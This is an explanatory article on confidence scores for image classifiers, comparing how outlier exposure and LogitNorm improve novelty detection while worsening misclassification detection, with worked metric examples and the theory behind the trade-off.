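# Training methods that trade novelty detection against misclassification detection

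## Two kinds of failure and one confidence score

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, and all of them make mistakes. Where a mistake could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, engineers attach a confidence score to each prediction and set a threshold. The system accepts predictions that score above the threshold and sends the other pictures to a person. This works only if untrustworthy predictions get low scores.

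Such predictions arise in two different ways. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize ten animals, including cats. It might label a blurred photograph of a cat "dog", even though "cat" is one of its ten classes. It might also label a photograph of a truck "horse", because it must output one of the ten classes even when none is correct.

Catching the blurred cat is misclassification detection, also called failure prediction. It means ranking a classifier's correct predictions above its wrong ones on inputs from known classes. Catching the truck is novelty detection, which means distinguishing inputs of unknown classes from inputs of known classes. Most of the literature calls this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Its difficulty depends on how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones. For a classifier trained to recognize dogs, a fox is near novelty and a truck is far novelty.

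### Logits, softmax and the top probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means more evidence for that class, but logits have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a classifier with $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

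The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), serves as its confidence score.

Suppose a sharp photograph of a cat produces a logit of 8 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight animals. The MSP is 0.99. The blurred cat might produce 3 for "dog", 2.5 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, which gives an MSP of 0.50 for the wrong answer. The truck might produce 2 for "horse" and 0 for everything else, which gives an MSP of 0.45. A threshold of 0.6 would send both the blurred cat and the truck to a person. But the exponential grows fast, so if something in the truck's outline raised the "horse" logit from 2 to 6, the MSP would jump to 0.98 and the truck would be accepted as a horse.

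Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a common starting point for both tasks. They knew that the number is misleading when taken at face value. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network's wrong predictions averaged 80%. The ranking of the scores was much more reliable, because correct predictions tended to have higher probabilities than wrong predictions or predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A system needs only this ranking to hand over its least trustworthy cases, and MSP provides it for any trained classifier with no extra computation.

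To measure the order they used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of good inputs accepted against the share of bad inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area has a simple reading as a probability, and it comes in two versions here:

- **Error AUROC** is the chance that a random correct prediction outscores a random error.
- **Novelty AUROC** is the chance that a random known-class input outscores a random novel one.

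Random scores give an AUROC of 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The blurred cat should score low for error AUROC because the classifier mislabeled it, but it should still score above the truck for novelty AUROC because it is a legitimate animal picture.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an error AUROC of 93% and a novelty AUROC of 96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 87% and 90%. The novel inputs in these image tests were photographs of scenes and random noise, which is far novelty. MSP did less well in some of their text experiments, where the novel inputs were closer to the training data. Novelty AUROC was 75% for newsgroup posts on subjects left out of training, and 61% for words from weblogs given to a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021)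 describes MSP as still hard to beat, and credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

### Six predictions by hand

While an AUROC summarises all thresholds, FPR95 is the share of errors (or of novel inputs) that pass at a single strict threshold, set so that 95% of the inputs that should pass do. A lower FPR95 is better.

Neither measure takes account of how many errors the classifier makes. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time can have the same error AUROC. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore built a measure from two older quantities. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve,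 and the area under it is the AURC. With $n$ predictions sorted from most to least confident,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{k}$$

AURC is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates. Lower is better, and because the values are small, researchers usually multiply them by 1,000.

Here are six predictions from the animal classifier, sorted by confidence.

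| Accepted so far | Latest prediction accepted | MSP | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sharp cat, correct | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | frog, correct | 0.95 | 2/6 | 0 |
| 3 | deer labelled "horse", wrong | 0.90 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | bird, correct | 0.80 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 5 | dog, correct | 0.60 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 6 | blurred cat labelled "dog", wrong | 0.50 | 6/6 | 2/6 |

Four correct predictions and two errors make eight pairs. All four correct predictions score higher than the blurred cat, and two score higher than the deer, so six of the eight pairs are in the right order and the error AUROC is 75%. With only four correct predictions, a threshold that accepts at least 95% of them must accept all four. That threshold also accepts the deer, one of the two errors, so FPR95 is 50%. The six selective risks sum to 1.117, so their mean is 0.1861, and multiplying by 1,000 gives an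 AURC of 186.1.

A perfect ranking would put both errors at the bottom. The risk would then be 1/5 at the fifth step and 2/6 at the sixth, for an AURC of 88.9. This is the lowest AURC any confidence score can reach without changing the predictions. Subtracting this minimum from the actual AURC leaves the excess, or E-AURC, which is 97.2 here. For a large test set with overall error rate $r$, Geifman and colleagues approximate the minimum by $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. In their CIFAR-100 example, the classifier got 29% of all images wrong but only about 6% of the half it was more confident about. A perfect ranking would still have given an AURC of about 48.

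Suppose that retraining corrects the prediction for the blurred cat and changes nothing else. The only remaining error is the deer, which ranks third in confidence. AURC improves from 186.1 to 158.3, but only because accuracy rises. Confidence separates correct predictions from errors less well than before. Only two of the five correct predictions now outscore the remaining error, so error AUROC falls from 75% to 40%. FPR95 rises to 100%, and E-AURC rises from 97.2 to 130.6.

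The same thing happens with real networks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 with and without mixup, a technique that trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. With mixup, AURC improved from 89.05 to 87.39, but error AUROC fell from 84.91% to 84.60% and E-AURC worsened from 49.71 to 53.38. AURC improved because accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which outweighed the poorer ranking.

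Error AUROC can mislead when it is considered alone. The retrained animal classifier has the same risk as before at every coverage below 100% and a lower risk at full coverage, so its users are never worse off. Its error AUROC still falls, because the cat it no longer misclassifies was an easy error to detect. A fall in error AUROC is most informative when accuracy has stayed the same or has also fallen.

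Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, raise a further objection, that AURC puts very heavy weight on errors near the top of the ranking. In a list of six, an error in first place adds 408 to the AURC, nearly fifteen times the 28 added by an error in last place. E-AURC has the same problem and, despite the subtraction, still varies with accuracy. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, accepted or not, before averaging over thresholds. An error in first place then weighs six times as much as one in last place. The change altered how confidence scores ranked against each other on five of their six datasets.

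AURC is still the most common measure of its kind. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows the same heavy weighting by rewriting AURC as an average loss in which each example's weight grows with its confidence rank, without limit toward the top. A few confident errors can therefore change AURC considerably, so small differences between methods deserve some suspicion unless error AUROC differs in the same direction.

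### Training on outliers

MSP comes from a network trained only on its own classes, so the animal classifier never learns what to output for a truck. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) addresses this with outlier exposure (OE), which adds a second set of pictures to training, all from outside the known classes. OE trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it is shown one of these pictures.

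The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(x')\big)\big]$$

The first part is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It averages over labelled pictures $x$ from the known classes and shrinks as the probability of the correct label $y$ approaches 1. The second part averages over outlier pictures $x'$. $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the network's output lies from it:

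$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}$$

The divergence is zero when all ten animals receive a probability of 0.1. It is 0.29 for the truck with an MSP of 0.45 and 3.12 for the truck classified as a horse at 0.98, so training pushes hardest on the outliers that the network classifies most confidently. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this second part of the loss counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. They wrote this part as a cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which trains the network identically because it differs from the divergence only by the constant $\log K$.

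Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich first took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing everything that also appeared in CIFAR. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the collection in 2020 because its automated assembly had brought in derogatory categories and offensive images (The Next Web, 2020). Later work commonly uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 random images. According to *Outlier Exposure*, the method's public code page, the three researchers removed pictures belonging to the CIFAR classes, pictures belonging to the classes of two scene datasets often used as novelty tests, and pictures with divisive metadata.

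Using the smaller set makes little difference, since 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as the full collection in the original experiments. Variety mattered more than quantity. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when they were its only outliers, and training on known images with added noise did not help the network recognise other kinds of novelty.

With MSP as the score, OE raised the average novelty AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 97.8% over eight kinds of novel input that were absent from training. The average rose from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 64.9% to 92.2% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The paper also reports FPR95 with the roles reversed, as the share of known images wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. On CIFAR-10 that share fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The gains were mostly on far novelty. When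 a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested with CIFAR-10 images as the novel input, many of them closely related to CIFAR-100 classes, novelty AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%.

The method caught on partly because unlabelled images are easy to collect and nobody needs to know in advance what kind of novelty the classifier will meet. Ten extra passes over the training data are enough to add OE to an existing network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, those passes raised the classification error only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with outliers from the beginning lowered it to 4.26%. The method also improved detectors that do not rely on MSP and worked on text as well as images.

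All of these results concern outliers such as the truck. The first part of the loss rewards high probability on the correct label and the second rewards low confidence on outliers, but neither compares the network's right answers with its wrong ones. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training on outliers also lowers a network's confidence when it misclassifies a familiar input, such as a blurred cat, and found that OE made these errors harder to detect. Does training a classifier to detect one kind of failure make it worse at detecting the other, and if so, why?

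## What the measurements show about outlier exposure and similar training

Most studies before 2021 tested either misclassification detection or novelty detection, but not both, so a method could improve one and worsen the other without anyone noticing. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, scored the same networks on both. They built the smaller of their two benchmarks from CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 groups of five, such as flowers or large carnivores. They used two classes from each group as the known classes, a set they call CIFAR-40, and the other three as near novelty. For far novelty, they used house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. The training outliers came from 158 classes of Tiny ImageNet, after they removed the 42 that overlapped with CIFAR-100.

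The results come from a ResNet18, a fairly small standard image classifier, trained five times with each method. OE improved the detection of far novelty, as its inventors intended. Novelty AUROC rose from 74.9% to 96.1% on house numbers and from 70.7% to 97.7% on textures. On near novelty, it fell slightly, from 72.2% to 71.1%.

When outliers were added to training, accuracy on the known classes fell from 74.4% to 72.9% and AURC rose from 75.3 to 93.6. The standard deviation of AURC between runs was 2.7 without outliers and 6.1 with them, so the rise of 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. Lower accuracy explains only about a quarter of the rise, since the lowest AURC possible at each accuracy, by Geifman and colleagues' approximation, went from 35.9 to 40.7. The remaining 13.5 or so reflects a poorer ranking of errors.

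The four other novelty methods in the comparison, three of them post-hoc scores, also raised AURC on the known classes, and two more than doubled it. Kim and colleagues then counted errors and novel images together as failures. OE still lowered this combined AURC, from 773 with ordinary training to 740, but the test contained several times as many novel images as known ones. Averaging the outputs of five ordinarily trained networks did slightly better, at 732, and also cut AURC on the known classes to 47.3, so detecting novelty better does not have to make errors harder to find.

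Their larger benchmark gave a different result. It used 200 ImageNet classes at full resolution, a much deeper network, and outliers from 394 other ImageNet classes. OE raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.2% and lowered AURC on the known classes from 42.1 to 34.4. A little over half of the AURC improvement comes from higher accuracy. The rest, about 3.6, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that OE did not harm the ranking than that it helped. Novelty detection also improved only slightly, by 0.6 to 1.8 points of AUROC depending on the novel dataset.

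Kim and colleagues infer that outlier exposure is sensitive to the choice of outliers. They may be right, but the two benchmarks also differ in network, resolution and amount of training data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the outliers.

### A poorer ranking at the same accuracy

The clearest evidence that OE damages the ranking itself comes from a network whose accuracy hardly changed. In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with and without the cleaned set of 300,000 random images as outliers, and took their novel images from Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy was 73.28% without OE and 73.54% with it. Novelty AUROC rose from 75.59% to 84.35%, while error AUROC fell from 85.68% to 84.00%.

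They also compared the novel images separately with the known images that the network classified correctly and with those it got wrong. Novelty AUROC is the average of these two comparisons, weighted by accuracy $a$:

$$\text{novelty AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

$A_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random novel image, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same chance for a random wrong prediction. Without OE, $A_{\text{correct}}$ was 84.69% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was 50.64%, so the network was about as confident in its mistakes on familiar classes as in its answers on novel images. With OE, $A_{\text{correct}}$ rose to 90.04% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ rose to 68.54%.

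With these numbers, the formula attributes about 4.2 points of the 8.8-point gain in novelty AUROC to correct predictions and 4.6 to errors. More than half of the gain therefore comes from misclassified images of known classes now scoring higher than novel images. In the animal example, the blurred cat now scores higher than the truck. This counts as success in novelty detection, but it doesn't help a system that should send both pictures to a person.

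The other part of the gain is useful, but whether it outweighs the poorer detection of errors depends on the mix of inputs the system receives. OE made this network 1.7 points worse at separating correct predictions from errors and 5.4 points better at separating correct predictions from novel images. When errors and novel images are counted together, OE improves the ranking once there is roughly one novel image for every three errors, which at this network's error rate means about one for every twelve known images. Cen and colleagues tested with as many novel images as known ones, and OE raised the combined AUROC from 84.90% to 88.78%. Zhu and colleagues point out that a deployed system mostly receives inputs from known classes.

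Cen and colleagues report the same breakdown for four other methods that train on real outlier images. All four had error AUROCs between 77.88% and 85.23%, lower than the ordinary network's. But these methods also differ from ordinary training in other ways. Adding outliers lowered error AUROC by 4.4 points in one method, compared with its closest counterpart without them. In another, it raised error AUROC by 11 points but lowered accuracy by nearly six points. So the evidence against OE is stronger than the evidence against training on outlier images in general.

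Starting from a network already trained on a large image collection raised error AUROC to 89.58% and novelty AUROC to 85.93%, although accuracy also rose sharply to 86.44%, which helps with both. Cen and colleagues suggest that the large collection may contain additional images of the known classes, which outlier sets exclude by design. They report one figure per method and no spread between runs, so a difference of 1.7 points in error AUROC needs support from repeated experiments.

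### Three networks, two datasets and LogitNorm

Zhu and colleagues provide that support in *OpenMix*. They trained ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet networks three times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their outliers were the same 300,000 random images, and they gave the outlier part of the loss the standard weight of 0.5. They also tested LogitNorm, a 2022 method from Wei and colleagues that improves novelty detection without training on outliers.

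LogitNorm changes how training treats the size of the logits. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy loss further just by making all the logits larger, so ordinary training encourages this growth and the network becomes overconfident. Suppose the two highest logits for an image are 3 and 2.5 and the other eight are 0. The top probability is 0.50. Doubling every logit raises it to 0.72, even though the logits keep the same proportions.

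LogitNorm removes the reward by scaling every set of logits to the same length before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}, \qquad \lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j^2}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the common length to $1/\tau$. Doubling the logits no longer changes the probabilities, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the proportions between the logits.

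The table gives the average AUROCs in percent. The novelty figures are averages over six sets of novel images, mostly scenes, textures and house numbers. "Standard" means ordinary training. All the networks use MSP as their confidence score.

| Dataset and network | Error AUROC, standard | Error AUROC, OE | Error AUROC, LogitNorm | Novelty AUROC, standard | Novelty AUROC, OE | Novelty AUROC, LogitNorm |
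|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 90.02 | 88.82 | 89.85 | 98.04 | 94.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 93.09 | 91.06 | 92.32 | 98.59 | 97.47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 91.44 | 88.70 | 91.55 | 98.20 | 96.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 83.81 | 79.56 | 74.21 | 86.33 | 82.50 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 86.36 | 82.23 | 77.96 | 90.07 | 86.60 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 84.25 | 78.14 | 76.79 | 88.51 | 82.10 |

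On CIFAR-100, OE raised novelty AUROC by about 12 points on every network and lowered error AUROC by 1.1 to 2.1 points. LogitNorm raised novelty AUROC less, by 5.3 to 8.6 points, and lowered error AUROC much more, by 5.4 to 8.1 points. The loss in error detection per point of novelty detection gained therefore varies between methods. LogitNorm uses no outliers, so outlier images cannot be the only cause of this kind of loss.

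The declines in performance from OE on CIFAR-100 are mostly too large to be noise. For WideResNet and DenseNet, error AUROC fell by around four times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. For ResNet110, it fell by 1.1 points, only a little over twice the larger standard deviation, which leaves some doubt with just three runs. The AURC results remove most of that doubt, since AURC rose by 11 to 21 on the three networks and no standard deviation exceeded 2.5.

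On CIFAR-10, by contrast, OE clearly lowered error AUROC only for DenseNet, by 1.7 points. For ResNet110 and WideResNet, error AUROC changed by 0.11 and 0.05 points, which is well within noise, as are the changes in AURC. LogitNorm lowered error AUROC on all three networks, though for ResNet110 the 1.3-point drop is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.84.

Error detection can get worse in practice even when error AUROC is unchanged. For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, FPR95 for errors rose from 30.15% to 38.78% after OE, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.6. On the 10,000 test images, a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions also accepts about 123 of the ordinary network's 409 errors, compared with about 173 of 447 after OE.

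The two measures disagree because OE made some correct predictions rank among the errors. The threshold has to drop further to keep 95% of correct predictions, which lets more errors through. Since AUROC barely changed, the ranking must have improved slightly elsewhere. An engineer would notice the extra errors when keeping nearly all correct predictions, but might not at a stricter threshold.

FPR95 also rose on the other two networks, from 43.33% to 46.89% for ResNet110 and from 38.64% to 45.86% for DenseNet. The DenseNet result is less certain than its size suggests, because FPR95 varied among the ordinary networks with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

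### Lost accuracy and lost ranking

OE and LogitNorm lowered accuracy as well as error AUROC in these experiments. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.30% to 71.16% with OE and to 71.68% with LogitNorm. Part of the rise in AURC therefore comes from lost accuracy, and the rest comes from poorer ranking. Zhu and colleagues also report E-AURC in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, and the rise in E-AURC reflects the part due to ranking.

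| CIFAR-100 network | Training | Rise in AURC | From lower accuracy | From poorer ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | OE | 14.01 | 6.96 | 7.05 |
| WideResNet | OE | 11.21 | 3.93 | 7.28 |
| DenseNet | OE | 20.85 | 9.81 | 11.04 |
| ResNet110 | LogitNorm | 28.95 | 5.21 | 23.74 |
| WideResNet | LogitNorm | 25.21 | 3.70 | 21.51 |
| DenseNet | LogitNorm | 50.24 | 11.01 | 39.23 |

Worse ranking accounts for half to two thirds of the increase in AURC from OE and about four fifths of the increase from LogitNorm. The two methods reduce accuracy by similar amounts, so LogitNorm's larger increase comes almost entirely from worse ranking. The increases are much smaller on CIFAR-10. With OE, AURC rose by 0.58 for ResNet110 (0.24 of it from E-AURC), 0.07 for WideResNet (0.01 from E-AURC) and 2.57 for DenseNet (2.21 from E-AURC).

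The division is only approximate, because E-AURC itself varies with accuracy. Less accurate networks also tend to have a lower error AUROC to begin with. An experiment by Cen and colleagues without outliers gives an idea of the size of this effect. They improved a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, first by varying the training images and then by training for longer. Accuracy rose from 59.41% to 68.83% and then 73.28%, while error AUROC rose from 82.47% to 85.13% and then 85.68%. Each point of accuracy came with 0.1 to 0.3 points of error AUROC.

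At the upper end of that range, the accuracy that Zhu and colleagues' networks lost on CIFAR-100 when trained with OE would explain a fall in error AUROC of about 0.6 points for ResNet110, 0.5 for WideResNet and 1.0 for DenseNet. The measured falls were larger, at 1.1, 2.1 and 2.0 points respectively. This comparison across different networks is rough, but it agrees with the result for the ResNet50 that lost 1.7 points of error AUROC and no accuracy.

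The loss of accuracy also looks easier to avoid than the loss of ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with outliers from the beginning made their CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate. In Cen and colleagues' experiments, OE barely changed ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered that of VGG13, an older and simpler design, from 75.07% to 71.71%. The loss of accuracy seems to depend heavily on the network and training details.

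### Independent checks

The two papers by Zhu and colleagues report identical figures for OE on CIFAR, so they count as one experiment with three runs per network. Cen and colleagues are a separate group but used the same 300,000 outlier images. Of the three groups, only Kim and colleagues used different outliers. Their CIFAR-40 result makes it unlikely that the harm is specific to one outlier set, but their ImageNet-200 result suggests that it may not occur in every setting. They also used a weight of 0.5 for the outlier part of the loss, so these experiments don't show whether a smaller weight would keep most of the gain in novelty detection with less harm to misclassification detection.

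Kim and colleagues also found that a version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, that is widely used in novelty tests contains artificial noise from faulty resizing. A simple measure of smoothness can pick out the affected images. Resized LSUN images are one of the six sets behind the novelty figures of Zhu and colleagues, so those averages may be somewhat too high. Even with correctly resized scenes, however, OE raised novelty AUROC on CIFAR-40 from 70.5% to 86.9%.

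*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a different outlier set, TIN-597. OE improved the detection of most kinds of novelty, though not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes that looked different from the training images. This result doesn't directly measure the ranking of errors, but it suggests that the modest accuracy losses on ordinary test images may understate the loss in use.

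Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested misclassification detection and novelty detection together on CIFAR-100, with three training runs per method. A ResNet-18 trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, classified slightly more images correctly than an ordinary network and was better at detecting handwritten digits as novel, but its AURC on the known classes was worse. The training methods they compared mostly mix or distort images and do not include OE or LogitNorm, so the result extends the pattern to another kind of training but adds no runs to the OE experiments of 2021 to 2024.

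## First explanation: the two tasks call for different quantities

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline in misclassification detection to the tasks themselves. The best possible scores for detecting errors and for detecting novelty are different functions of the input. Training that moves a single confidence score closer to the best novelty score therefore moves it further from the best error score, regardless of the network used.

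### The best rule for each task

Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction costs 1 and handing an input to a person costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that a known-class input $x$ belongs to class $y$. A classifier that predicts the likeliest class is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$, which is also the expected cost of accepting its answer. Handing over is cheaper when

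$$\max_y p(y \mid x) < 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With $c = 0.2$, the system hands over every input whose top probability is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that above this threshold, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision. MSP is the network's estimate of the top probability.

For novelty, the relevant quantities are two densities. $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ measures how common inputs like $x$ are among known-class inputs, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ how common they are among novel ones. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs comes from known classes and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best rule rejects $x$ when

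$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When half of the inputs are known, this means rejecting an input if it is more common among novel inputs than among known ones. Changing that share, or how serious each kind of error is, moves the threshold, but the ratio of the two frequencies is still the best way to rank inputs.

Neither quantity determines the other. If someone relabelled half of the cat photographs "dog" at random, the top probability for cats would fall to about 0.5 while the density ratio stayed the same. Labelled examples of the known classes are enough to estimate the top probability, but the density ratio also depends on what the novel inputs look like. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no algorithm trained only on known-class data can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for rejecting both errors and novel inputs, unless it makes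 assumptions about how the data are distributed. This is a reason to add outliers to training.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that Chow's rule can also be written as a density ratio. But that ratio compares the known data with an idealised version of the same data, weighted towards inputs on which the classifier does well, and does not involve novel inputs.

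### Two classes on a line

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with two bell-shaped classes on a line, and the example below adds numbers to their illustration. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs by a single measurement $x$, which is normally distributed around −2 for cats and around 2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Cats and dogs are equally common. Novel inputs are as common as known ones and are spread evenly between −8 and 8. Chow's rule uses $c = 0.2$. The setup is symmetric around 0, so the table shows only the dogs' side.

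| $x$ | Top class probability | Known density divided by novel density | Chow's rule | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 | reject | reject |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.18 | accept | accept |
| 2 | over 0.999 | 3.19 | accept | accept |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.43 | accept | reject |
| 6 | over 0.999 | 0.001 | accept | reject |

Chow's rule rejects everything between −0.35 and 0.35. The density-ratio rule rejects almost the same strip, from −0.33 to 0.33, because few cats or dogs fall there. This overlap helps to explain why MSP works as a baseline for both tasks.

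The two rules give different results for inputs beyond the classes. The density-ratio rule rejects everything further out than 3.52 on either side, while the top probability keeps rising towards 1. About 6% of the cats and dogs lie in this outer region, and the classifier labels practically all of them correctly. A system that used the density ratio to find errors would reject these animals unnecessarily.

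In this example, ranking by top probability gives an AUROC of 96% for errors and 25% for novelty, which is far worse than chance. Ranking by density ratio gives 88% for errors and 81% for novelty. The example exaggerates the conflict. MSP detected novelty far better than chance in the CIFAR experiments, so many real novel images must receive fairly low top probabilities.

The top probability (MSP) can miss novelty because it is the probability of the likeliest class given that the input belongs to a known one. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. If an input has a 99% chance of belonging to an unknown class and a 1% chance of being a cat, its top probability among the known classes is still 1. They prove that for any MSP threshold there are cases in which using it gives the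 wrong decision about novelty on every input.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked through a similar example with three known classes and novel inputs clustered at the centre of one of them. The density ratio had a novelty AUROC of 88%, against 76% for the top probability. The top probability did better on a measure of the classifier's accuracy on the known inputs it accepts, with 86% against 82% for the density ratio. Every score was computed from the exact distributions, so estimation error does not explain the reversal.

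For a system that should reject both kinds of failure, Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same form of optimal score:

$$s(x) = \Big(1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\Big) + \mu\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The system rejects inputs with a high $s(x)$. The weight $\mu$ depends on how harmful it is to accept novel inputs. At $\mu = 0$ the formula reduces to Chow's rule, and as $\mu$ grows the ranking approaches that of the density ratio. In the three-class example, Franc and colleagues required the system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. No threshold on the top probability met this requirement. The density ratio met it with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known inputs, and the best weighted sum with 13.3%.

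For one fixed set of penalties, $s(x)$ is a single number, so one confidence score can in principle do the combined task perfectly. That score cannot also give the best ranking on each task separately, and some fall in error AUROC may be reasonable if the score detects more novel inputs. Systems with two separate scores don't have to fix this trade-off during training.

### What outlier exposure learns with unlimited data

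The loss that defines OE shows which combination of the two quantities it produces. Let $q_y$ be the probability that the network gives class $y$ for input $x$. From here on, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of the training outliers, which may differ from that of the novel inputs met later. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to choose its output separately for each input, the part of the loss that depends on the output at $x$ is

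$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_{y=1}^{K} p(y \mid x)\log q_y \;-\; \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\sum_{y=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log q_y$$

The first sum comes from labelled known images and the second from outliers with a uniform target. Collecting the terms for each class gives $-\sum_y w_y \log q_y$, with weights

$$w_y = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

Such a sum is smallest when the probabilities $q_y$ are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and dividing by this total gives the ideal output:

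$$q_y = a(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1-a(x)}{K}, \qquad a(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

MSP is then $a(x)$ times the true top probability, plus $(1-a(x))/K$. Here $a(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a known image rather than an outlier, if known images and outliers occur in the ratio 1 to $\lambda$. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same result and conclude that OE's score mixes the answers to the novelty and classification questions.

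In a classifier with ten classes, suppose one familiar image has a true top probability of 0.9 but resembles the outliers, with $a = 0.5$. It scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5/10 = 0.50$. Another familiar image has a true top probability of 0.6 and looks nothing like the outliers, so $a = 1$ and it scores 0.60. OE ranks the second image higher, even though its prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for the first.

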